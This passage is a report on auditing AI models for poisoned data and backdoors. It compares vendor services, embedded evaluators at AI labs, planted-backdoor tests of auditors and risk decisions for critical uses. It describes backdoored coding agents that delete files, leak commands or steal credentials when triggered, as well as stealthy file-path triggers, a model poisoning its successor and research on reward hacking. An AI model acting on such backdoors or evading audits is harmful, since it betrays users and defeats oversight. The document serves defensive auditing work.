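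Other vendors claim more. Cisco says in a May 2026 data sheet that its AI Defense product identifies malicious code, poisoned data and model backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' product page, *AI Supply Chain Security*, also advertises backdoor detection, and the company's documentation, *Prisma AIRS*, specifically mentions "neural backdoors". Neither the data sheet nor the product page gives a detection rate or explains how the scan finds a learned backdoor.

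Palo Alto Networks gives a response time of under 200 milliseconds. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and even a fast disk needs more than a second to read that much. For a model this size, so fast a response probably comes from an earlier scan or from only part of the file. The company says it has scanned over three million third-party models and other items, so stored results are plausible. The buyer should ask what the earlier scan tested.

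In a data pipeline review, consultants examine where the training data comes from, who can change it and how it gets into training. IOActive's *AI/ML Security Services* describes this most fully. The company looks for ways to poison the data, weak validation and gaps in provenance, and it reviews the examples with the most influence on the model, which could reveal some poisoned ones. It also checks how the developer signs, stores and moves the weights. Most findings concern what an attacker could have done. If the consultants report that any registered user can upload training images, the developer has a weakness to fix but still doesn't know whether anyone has exploited it.

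Red teamers attack the running system, mostly with prompts. Cisco's automated version covers more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories, including over 45 kinds of prompt injection. Red teaming is useful against jailbreaks, and it can also test for malicious documents among those the system retrieves, as Hacken's *AI Red Teaming* does. But testers would have to guess the trigger to find a backdoor in the weights.

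A buyer worried about a poisoned model therefore needs the weights scan and the data pipeline review. File scans and red teaming are useful for other reasons.

### What the companies offer in December 2026

Most consultancies combine several of these services. NCC Group's *AI Security Testing Services* lists data poisoning among the attacks the company tests for, and KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing* includes data poisoning detection. ControlPlane's consultants start with the platform, credentials and data paths before turning to prompts, according to *Security for the AI you are racing to ship*. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* does not use the word "poisoning", but the company's pipeline assessment covers data provenance and ways to change data or model parameters. Mindgard's *What is Data Poisoning?* is a guide that also promotes the company's products. HiddenLayer sells its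 scanner directly and through Microsoft.

The table shows what the companies say about themselves. "None mentioned" means the company doesn't offer a certificate or badge in its description of the service.

| Company | Work relevant to poisoning | Access it needs | What the customer gets | Certificate or badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC Group | Tests for data poisoning attacks; reviews the production pipeline | Staff interviews, design documents, the AI system | Full report with recommendations | None mentioned |
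| IOActive | Looks for poisoning opportunities and provenance gaps; checks custody of weights | Data and pipeline; model internals "where access allows" | Logs, replay scripts, prioritised fixes, retest | None mentioned |
| KoreLogic | Data poisoning detection, provenance verification, training pipeline integrity | Not specified | Summary, technical findings, roadmap | None mentioned |
| ControlPlane | Assesses training pipelines; models threats from data collection onwards | Models, pipelines, data flows and the platform under them | Threat models, reproducible findings, recommended controls | None mentioned |
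| Trail of Bits | Analyses data provenance and the pipeline | Pipeline, software and hardware | Report, runnable demonstrations, retest of fixes | None mentioned |
| Hacken | Tests for poisoned lookup documents; validates model provenance | A staging copy or sandbox | Prioritised fixes, free retest; usually 3–5 weeks | "Secured by Hacken" badge |
| Mindgard | Recommends injecting manipulated data and searching for triggers; sells automated discovery and monitoring | Not specified | Inventory of AI components; alerts while the system runs | None mentioned |
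| HiddenLayer | Scans for malware and checks model integrity | The model file | Scan results | Verification on the model card in Microsoft's catalogue |
| Cisco | Scans for poisoned data and model backdoors | Model files and repositories | A risk score for each item | None mentioned |
| Palo Alto Networks | Scans for malicious code and backdoors | Model files, which can stay on the customer's systems | Scan results and policy checks | None mentioned |

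Modulus' *AI Security* also covers poisoned training data and untrusted third-party models. IOActive's service, as described, comes closest to a full poisoning audit because it covers the training data and weights as well as the running system.

When Dang described the HiddenLayer verification, its scans did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned themselves, models they had imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models such as those in the Azure OpenAI Service.

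Several of these businesses have changed owners or direction. Cisco now owns Robust Intelligence, an early specialist in scanning models. Palo Alto Networks owns Protect AI and says it has finished integrating the firm's technology (Palo Alto Networks, 2025, *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation*). *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike announced plans in November 2026 to buy the two companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, which would add monitoring and pre-deployment testing of AI agents to its platform. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September to expand its protection for systems in use (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). NCC Group considered the future of its cyber business and decided in June to remain a listed company, and it was not discussing a sale, according to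 its *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review*.

Product names change. Palo Alto Networks' AI Model Security, for example, is now part of AI Supply Chain Security. A contract should specify the tests and the files, because a product name may cover something different a year later.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Customers of the largest AI companies usually can't commission such an audit, because these companies rarely share their models' weights or training data. But since October 2026, a few outside assessors have gained access to internal information at two of these companies.

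At Anthropic, the assessors come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like" and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that METR publishes its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

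OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They are to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend).

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask for any non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce accepts no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

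Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms don't meet the promise.

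None of these projects has announced that it aims to find data poisoned by outsiders. Transluce is examining OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Apollo Research comes closer by looking for models that try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mentions a model trying to poison its successor as a danger that can arise long before release. A model could do this if it wrote training examples for the next one. METR's work at Anthropic is broad enough to include poisoning, but the six people doing it can't examine everything.

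Embedded assessors would be well placed to do this work if a laboratory asked them to. They might be able to see the list of data sources, the training logs and the snapshots of the weights, which outside auditors of these companies rarely get. For now, their presence isn't evidence that anybody has checked the training data for poison.

### Agreeing the scope, threat model and access

If a hospital group wants an independent audit of LungView 2.1 before buying it, the contract should identify the files by their digests and list the data sources and the attacks the auditor will consider. A request to "assess the AI security of LungView" is too vague, because a firm could satisfy it by scanning the files and spending a week attacking the login page, without testing the model for poisoning.

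The threat model determines which tests make sense, and the tests determine what the developer has to provide.

| Possible attacker | What the auditor does | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| A user who uploaded cases to the teaching website | Inspects all 20 images and repeats the training without them | The images and the training program |
| A bribed labeller | Has another radiologist read the labeller's X-rays | The images, the labels and a record of who labelled each |
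| The publisher of the base model | Scans the base model and the finished model | Both weights files |
| An employee of the developer | Compares the training record with the delivered file | Logs, snapshots and access records |

Some of this work is manageable. If one labeller handled 1% of the training set, or 1,184 X-rays, a second radiologist could read them all in about 20 hours at one minute each. Reading a random 100 would take less than two hours, but if the labeller had altered only ten labels, the sample would have about a 41% chance of missing all of them.

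The hospitals should write this access into the purchase contract, because the developer will have much less reason to open its archive once it has been paid. If the developer wants to protect its data, the auditor can work on the developer's premises and take away only the findings. If the developer offers only an account for submitting X-rays, the auditor can't do any of the work in the table. The hospitals would then be paying for red teaming, and the contract should describe the work that way.

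### Planting backdoors to test the auditor

An audit that finds no backdoor may have missed one. To check how reliable the auditor is, the buyer can plant backdoors in some of a set of models and count how many the auditor finds. The test only works if the auditor doesn't know which models are poisoned, as in the TrojAI competitions. Mindgard recommends injecting manipulated data into the training pipeline and measuring the effect, which shows how vulnerable the pipeline is but doesn't test the auditor.

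The hospitals could ask a second firm to make 40 copies of LungView. The firm would fine-tune 20 on poisoned X-rays and 20 on harmless ones, because if the clean copies were left unchanged, the auditor could identify the backdoored ones just by comparing weights. It would confirm that each backdoor works and vary the triggers, using marks in the corner of some images and natural features, such as a pacemaker, in others. It should also make some backdoors less reliable, since these caused trouble for several TrojAI detectors.

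The auditor then receives the 40 copies in random order, along with the real LungView under a neutral name, and isn't told how many have a backdoor. It has to judge each file without comparing it with the others, because a normal audit involves only one file. The second firm keeps the digests of the backdoored copies and deletes the files afterwards, so that no hospital installs one by mistake.

Suppose the auditor finds 17 of the 20 backdoors. The measured detection rate is 85%, but the auditor may have been lucky or unlucky. If its true rate is *p* and its successes are independent, the chance of finding exactly *k* of the 20 is

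C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* backdoors out of 20. With a true rate of 62%, the chance of finding 17 or more is only about 2.5%. With a true rate of 97%, the chance of finding 17 or fewer is also about 2.5%. The result therefore supports a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%, with 95% confidence.

How much a pass should reassure the hospitals depends heavily on where the auditor's true detection rate falls in that range. If they initially put the chance of a backdoor in LungView at 1% and the auditor never raises false alarms, a pass lowers that chance to 0.03% at the top of the range but only to about 0.4% at the bottom. Even if the auditor found 20 out of 20 planted backdoors, the result would be consistent with any detection rate above 83%. Testing with more planted backdoors narrows the range. If the auditor found 85 out of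 100, the range would run from about 76% to 91%.

The clean copies guard against an auditor who flags everything. If the auditor flags none of the 20 clean copies, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, by the same calculation.

The hospitals should also look at which backdoors the auditor missed. It may have found all 16 that were triggered by a mark but only one of the four triggered by a natural feature. The average of 85% would then be misleading, because an attacker can choose the kind the auditor tends to miss. Finding one in four is consistent with a detection rate for that kind of anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

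This check mainly measures automated methods, because consultants could hardly examine 41 files by hand in the three to five weeks that Hacken quotes for most projects. The detection rate also applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. For a large language model, the second firm could plant backdoors with low-rank adapters, which take little compute to train, but the results might not apply to a backdoor from pretraining.

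A similar check works for the data review. The second firm alters some images in a copy of the training set and counts how many the reviewers find. It should alter them in several different ways, since reviewers who notice one strange mark will probably find every image that has it.

### The report and the retest

Some firms promise reports that others can check. IOActive supplies the prompts and scripts to reproduce each problem, and repeats its tests with different random settings to tell consistent failures from random ones. Trail of Bits rates each attack's severity and difficulty and includes a runnable demonstration. For a poisoning audit, the report should also include the digests, the threat model, and the number and kinds of planted backdoors the auditors found and missed.

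As in Transluce's terms at OpenAI, the auditor should also state what access it requested, what the developer refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Otherwise, "we found no evidence of poisoning" could mean that the developer never let the auditor see the labels.

Retesting is harder for poisoning than for ordinary software flaws. IOActive repeats the same tests after a fix, and Hacken offers a free retest to confirm that each patch works. But if an auditor finds that a white mark makes LungView miss cancers, the developer could fine-tune the model until that exact mark has no effect. The model would then pass the original test, although a slightly larger mark might still cause missed cancers. In the sleeper agent experiments, adversarial training sometimes hid the bad behaviour in this way.

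A better remedy is to find the poisoned images, remove them and train a new model from a trusted starting point. The auditor then has to examine the new model from the beginning. If the buyer repeats the planting check, the buyer needs new backdoors, because the auditor has already seen the old ones.

### Signs of a weak audit

- The firm advertises backdoor detection, but when asked it describes only a search for malicious code.
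- It needs nothing from the developer except an account on the running system.
- The developer chose which data sources the auditor would examine, and the report doesn't explain why it left out the others.
- The auditor refuses the planting check, or offers a detection rate from backdoors it made itself.
- The report calls the model "free of poisoning" without giving a threat model or a detection rate.
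- It covers an earlier version, or an uncompressed model when the buyer will run a compressed one.
- The firm promises a badge before it has started work.

### Independence and the lack of published results

Many of these firms sell fixes as well as tests. Cisco uses its test results to generate guardrails for the same model, and ControlPlane helps customers implement the controls it recommends. This can be convenient for a developer who wants to fix its own system, but a buyer who wants an impartial opinion should know that it gives the auditor a reason to find problems its own products solve. As security vendors buy specialist testers, fewer firms will be free of this conflict.

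An auditor's other customers can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI brought ControlPlane into the external red teaming of four of its products, including GPT-4o and Deep Research. That experience is useful, but a buyer who wants an audit of a product based on an OpenAI model should ask whether ControlPlane still works for OpenAI. It also helps if the buyer, rather than the developer, chooses and pays the auditor.

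Social ties between an auditor and a company can be a problem even when the company pays the auditor nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. In terms published a month later, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, which answers part of this criticism, but the arrangement is still voluntary and the social ties remain.

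Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture on evaluation, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture is therefore a business partner of the company it is evaluating. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

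Buyers also have very little evidence of how well commercial auditors perform. Trail of Bits advertises that "we publish everything", but it lists only two public AI assessments, both from 2023. They are a four-week review of YOLOv7, a model that locates objects in images, and a two-week review of SafeTensors, a file format for model weights. Hacken advertises 2,224 public audits without saying how many concerned AI, and most of the customers it names are blockchain or cryptocurrency businesses. No published commercial audit seems to give a detection rate for planted backdoors.

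Confidentiality explains some of this, since few developers want their weaknesses made public. But a firm could publish its results on planted backdoors without naming a customer, because the backdoors are not the customer's fault. Until firms do, a buyer should ask each candidate for a redacted report from an earlier poisoning audit and for its results on models backdoored by someone else. A firm that can provide neither may still be competent, but the planting check will be the buyer's only real evidence of that.

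## Whether to use an uncertified model in critical and non-critical settings

Most buyers will have to decide without a certificate. Even after a good audit, a buyer will usually have only a detection rate, some training records and a list of things the developer refused to show. Whether that is enough depends mainly on what the model could do if it had a backdoor.

### What makes a use critical

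A use is critical if a wrong or hostile output could cause death, serious injury, large financial loss or the failure of an essential service. This depends on the worst possible output, because an attacker can choose it. For example, software that schedules maintenance for a hospital's lifts is critical if it can also stop them, since a hostile output could trap a patient on the way to surgery. This is true even if the software's usual mistake is to send the engineer a week early.

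Whether a loss is "large" depends on who bears it. A loss of €50,000 could close a small shop but would hardly matter to a bank. An organisation should decide what amount counts as large before it looks at products. Otherwise, it may be tempted to set the amount just above the risk of the product it likes.

### Where existing rules draw the line

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mostly by area of use. Its high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, software that ranks job applicants, and systems that triage emergency patients. AI in a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device, is also high-risk if that law requires an outside assessment. The list only partly matches the definition above. For example, it generally doesn't include a bank's coding agent, though a compromised one could cost the bank a lot of money.

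The Act doesn't require a certificate against poisoning, even for high-risk systems. Once the postponed rules apply, the provider must meet the qualified duty in Article 15(5) and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must monitor it and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Under European medical device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require an outside assessment, which covers clinical evidence and risk management but needn't include a search for backdoors. The class also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a hospital that uses an administrative tool to make clinical decisions may be relying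 on software that nobody has assessed for that use.

Aviation has the strictest tradition. The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it must be, and the usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. No backdoor test comes close to supporting such a figure. For AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that they prepare for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). A system that flies with no human involvement would seem to fall outside both levels, so aviation also distinguishes AI systems by how much they do alone.

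For industrial control systems, the main guidance is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. It places language models mostly in a plant's business network and smaller predictive models closer to the machines. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because they are unreliable and can invent information. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual control.

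None of these rules bars a model just because it lacks a certificate against poisoning.

### Barring uncertified models from critical uses

The best argument for barring uncertified models from critical settings is that makers of other dangerous products have to show that they are safe before selling them. An aircraft maker, for example, has to prove that its design is safe, and the airline doesn't have to prove that it is unsafe. A backdoor can also be worse than an ordinary fault, because an attacker could trigger it at every hospital on the same day, leaving nowhere to send patients. A bar would also give developers a strong reason to pay for better records and proofs.

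But developers can't comply if nobody can issue a suitable certificate. None of the six schemes examined earlier offers one, and *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) points out that there is no established procedure for downloaded models. Pogorelec quotes Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". A law that required such proof would either ban every model or create a market for certificates that mean very little.

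A more modest certificate, like the sample one for LungView, is possible for some narrow models but not yet for large language models. Requiring one would exclude language models, which is close to what CISA already recommends for safety decisions in a power station.

Barring an uncertified model can also cause deaths. Suppose a triage model saves four patients a year whom nurses would have left waiting too long, but a triggered backdoor would kill 20 before staff stopped using the model. Barring the model saves lives on balance only if the chance of such an attack is above one in five per year. The actual chance seems far lower for one hospital in peacetime. However, the hospital needs good evidence that the model saves four lives a year, and the calculation leaves out the extra harm if every hospital's model failed during a war.

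Barring uncertified models makes most sense where an older method works nearly as well. CISA advises operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. If a simple pressure valve can shut down a boiler safely, the operator gains little by using a model that might contain a backdoor.

### Limiting what a backdoor could do

An organisation can assume that the model may have a backdoor and design the rest of the system to limit the harm it could cause, instead of trying to prove that the model is clean. *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), a post by the software consultancy Caimito Agile Life, explains that this can work for agents because the model only requests actions, which other software carries out. Telling the model to protect secrets may influence its behaviour, but a restriction in the operating system can stop it from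 reading them.

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. For industrial plants, CISA recommends sending data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network. It also suggests contracts that let the operator switch off AI features, and thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI.

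These measures work against backdoors that no scanner can find, and they also limit ordinary mistakes. The buyer can use them without the training data or the developer's cooperation.

Permission limits work much less well for advice. An operating system can block a command that deletes files, but no permission setting can detect that a model has wrongly called a problem "not urgent". Only an independent check can do that, and a second model is not independent if both come from the same poisoned base model. People are often poor checkers too. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless commands today probably won't read the next one carefully. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it.

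Switching off the model can also be difficult. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The question wasn't specifically about AI, but a plant that can't run by hand for more than 48 hours has no fallback if it needs a week to replace a suspect model and has no other automatic system.

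### Relying on monitoring

Others would put monitoring first because it checks the model that is actually running, whereas a certificate lapses when someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. Monitoring can also catch malicious documents that the model looks up, which a certificate for the training data wouldn't cover.

Monitoring works best when harm builds up slowly and can be undone. It is a poor defence when a single output can cause the harm, as when an agent deletes a project with one command. A user who checks only the results may also miss an attack. In some of the attacks that Syros and colleagues tested, the agent ran the hostile command and then finished the user's task as usual. The monitor has to record the commands themselves, and the system has to block dangerous ones before they run.

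Discovering a poisoned model late can be very expensive. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee, a poisoned coding agent adds security flaws to American software for nine months before anyone notices. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and companies have to rewrite years of work. Banerjee doubts that such a broad backdoor would stay hidden, but the damage from any backdoor in a coding agent would grow the longer it went undetected.

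Repairing the model may not return it to its original state either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent can still recognise the trigger after cleaning has stopped the attack. A team therefore can't conclude that the backdoor is completely gone just because the attack fails after a repair.

For most critical uses, limits on the harm a model can do should come first because they don't depend on detecting anything. Monitoring then helps with whatever gets past those limits. If a single output could kill someone and nothing outside the model would stop it, the argument for barring uncertified models is convincing, even though the developer may have no way to get a certificate.

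### When a non-critical use stops being one

Most non-critical uses need no certificate. If the worst a model can do is suggest a bad title for a newsletter, an audit would waste money. But the use has to actually be non-critical, and giving the model tools can make it critical.

In November 2026, Syros and colleagues at Microsoft and Northeastern University published results from putting backdoors into two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and running them in the popular coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Pi. These tools let the models act on the user's computer, whereas in a chat window they could only have produced text. An agent that came across the trigger while working could delete the user's working folder, leak every command the user typed afterwards, or open the computer to remote control.

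The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time on software projects that the models hadn't seen in training. Without the trigger, the harmful command almost never appeared. After further training, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, compared with 31.0% for the clean original. A developer choosing between them by that benchmark might well have preferred the poisoned one.

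The results also depended on the coding tool. The attack on one version of the smaller model succeeded 97% of the time in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex. The team could also tie a backdoor to one tool, so that the trigger never activated it in another. A buyer who tests the model in a different tool from the one their staff use could miss the attack.

The attack failed on unfamiliar projects when the team added only one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The study also assumes that the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and then publishes the model, so it doesn't show that a stranger could do the same to a large company's model by posting on the web. But simpler attacks can be cheap. Caimito Agile Life describes a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery that used 125 poisoned examples and less than $50 of computing. In all 50 tests with the trigger,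 the 7-billion-parameter model requested a credential-stealing command, and it behaved normally in 50 tests without the trigger. Those tests were probably much easier than the long coding tasks in the Microsoft study.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that attackers can use poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models to run commands on a victim's computer. A company that fine-tunes its own agent on examples from the internet therefore faces some of this risk.

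A model's use can also shift gradually from trivial tasks to important ones. Caimito Agile Life describes a coding agent that finishes a useful change, then needs access to another repository, a deployment account and finally credentials. Each request is reasonable, but together they give the agent enough access to shut down the company's website. Reliance on a model's advice can grow in the same way. A hospital might first use a model to summarise staff meetings, then use the same model for patient handovers, until a doctor relies on a summary that leaves out an allergy.

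The organisation should repeat its assessment whenever someone gives the model a new tool or data source, or starts to act on its output in a new way. These changes don't alter the weights, so comparing digests won't reveal them.

### Wide and narrow triggers

Banerjee suggests worrying less about backdoors because the ones that are easier to hide do less harm. Testers would probably notice a backdoor that activates in many situations, such as in all American code. A backdoor triggered only by an obscure phrase, such as "var_47", is harder to find, but it affects only the few users whose code contains that phrase.

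This usefully counters the idea that one poisoned model could easily ruin everything, but many backdoors could fall between the two cases. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one request in 100,000. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the model handles 10 million requests a day, the backdoor activates about 100 times a day. Even a tester who hits the trigger may not recognise a subtle security flaw as an attack.

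A narrow trigger can also have a very valuable target. Banerjee acknowledges that spies could put the phrase into code they had already broken into. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that correctly repaired security flaws in ordinary projects, but also added an extra line when repairing the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The line was harmless, but an attacker could have chosen a harmful one. The trigger was the project's file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for.

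Sometimes the victim's own data triggers a backdoor. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a particular company's name as the trigger. These paths appear constantly on that company's computers but rarely elsewhere, so most other users would never see the backdoor activate. The hostile command downloaded a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

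Banerjee also describes a "viral" backdoor, in which one triggered agent passes the trigger phrase to other agents built on the same model, so the phrase could spread widely. Nobody seems to have observed this outside a laboratory.

Banerjee's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring if the model is popular and the buyer is an unlikely target, but much less so for a power company or a defence contractor.

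### Putting a price on the risk

A rough calculation helps to decide how much effort a model deserves:

expected yearly loss = chance of a backdoor × yearly chance that someone triggers it × damage

Suppose the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that someone triggers an existing backdoor in a given year is 1 in 10. The chance of an attack each year is then 1 in 10,000. If an attack would cause €50 million of damage, the expected loss is €5,000 a year. If it would cause €50,000 of damage, the expected loss is €5 a year.

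With €5 a year at stake, almost any audit costs more than it could save. With €5,000 a year at stake, some free precautions and perhaps a cheap scan are worthwhile, but a €40,000 audit isn't.

The €5,000 estimate is too low, however, because the calculation uses the same probabilities for both targets, and attackers prefer valuable ones. An attacker who could cause €50 million of damage has good reason to spend months poisoning the right model and delivering the trigger. If that effort raises the chance of a backdoor to 1 in 100 and the yearly chance of triggering it to 1 in 2, the expected loss becomes €250,000 a year. An audit that removed even half of that risk would pay for itself within months.

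Attackers already target critical infrastructure. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. In August 2026, US agencies warned of an "active threat" from attackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Neither report describes a poisoned model. Many of the affected water systems had devices with default passwords or none, and an attacker who can log in that easily doesn't need a backdoor. Poisoning will become more attractive to attackers as operators fix these simpler problems.

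If a bakery and a bank use the same model weights, any backdoor aimed at the bank is also in the bakery's copy. The chance of a backdoor is the same for both, but the attacker has little reason to trigger it at the bakery.

An organisation can also have a small expected loss but still risk a loss it wouldn't survive. A company with €10 million in reserves can afford an expected loss of €5,000 a year, but a single €50 million loss would bankrupt it. It should therefore limit the possible damage even if the expected loss looks small. A hospital also shouldn't treat deaths as a financial cost that savings can offset.

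### Six questions before using a model

An organisation can work through these questions in an afternoon for a simple tool. For a critical use, the answers should be in writing.

1. What is the worst thing the model could do? Assume that an attacker writes the output, and include what people would do if they believed it.
2. How exposed is the model to attackers? Ask who could have changed the data or the weights, and who could deliver a trigger. Public emails, web pages and uploaded images all give strangers a way in. A model that reads only internal data is less exposed, but a date or the company's own name could still be the trigger.
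3. What evidence is there about this exact file? It could include a matching digest, training records, a scan with a known detection rate or an independent audit. If the model is a fine-tuned version of another, the organisation can also compare the two. The Lazarus backdoor took edits to fewer than ten neurons, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, so a few large changes are suspicious.
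4. Who or what would catch a bad output? A check counts only if it doesn't rely on the model's answer and happens before the harm.
5. Which permissions can the organisation remove without making the model useless?
6. How quickly can staff switch the model off, and what would they use instead? They should try this before they need it.

If the worst outcome isn't critical, the organisation can use the model with few precautions and note what would make it reconsider. If the worst outcome is critical, the decision depends on questions 4 and 5. The organisation shouldn't use the model unless an independent check or a hard limit on permissions can prevent the harm, or a robustness certificate covers both the bad output and every attack that is realistic under question 2. Good evidence under question 3 makes an attack less likely, but a clean scan alone shouldn't replace the check or the limit.

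### A summariser, a coding agent and a triage model

The table applies the questions to three invented products, none of which has a certificate against poisoning.

| | Meeting summariser | Coding agent | Hospital triage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible action | Misstates a decision or leaks the transcript | Steals credentials, deletes code or adds a security flaw | Sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue |
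| Exposure to attackers | Anyone who speaks in the meeting | Anyone whose code or web pages it reads | Patients, and anyone who can edit their notes |
| Evidence held | Digest from a known publisher | Benchmark scores from an unknown publisher | Training records and an independent audit |
| Independent checks | People who attended | Tests and a human reviewer | A nurse who assesses the patient first |
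| Permissions | Reads one transcript, no network | Works in a sandbox without real credentials | Can raise a patient's priority but not lower it |
| Switching off | Someone takes notes | Developers write the code themselves | The nurse's order stands |
| Decision | Use it | Use it only within these limits, and look for a better-documented model | Use it only as a second opinion |

The summariser is the easy case because the company has removed its network access. It can still write a false summary, but someone who attended the meeting will probably notice an important mistake. The company has to answer the questions again if it later lets the summariser email action points to customers, or if directors who missed the meeting start to approve payments based on the summary.

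The coding agent needs more care because the code it writes may later run on the company's servers, outside the sandbox that stops the agent from stealing a password. A developer other than the one who gave the agent the task should review its changes, especially those that nobody asked for. Tests help only if someone wrote them without the agent. For payment software or medical equipment, the company should choose a model with better evidence behind it, because a reviewer could miss a well-hidden flaw.

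The triage model is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and it may also be a medical device. The hospital gets most of its protection by having the nurse give each patient a priority before seeing the model's answer. The model can then move a patient up but never down, so a "not urgent" answer caused by poisoning has no effect. The patient is no worse off than without the model, provided that nurses don't become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

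An attacker could still make the model mark everybody as urgent, which would delay care for the patients who really are urgent. The hospital can set an alarm on the share of patients whose priority the model raises. If that share is normally 8% and one morning reaches 40%, staff switch the model off and go back to the nurses' order. A motorway accident could cause a false alarm, but the hospital loses little by working without the model for a few hours.

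This arrangement saves no nursing time, and saving time may be why the hospital wanted the model. But the hospital should refuse if managers propose to let the model triage patients alone, because that would remove the only independent check, and the audit wouldn't make up for its loss.
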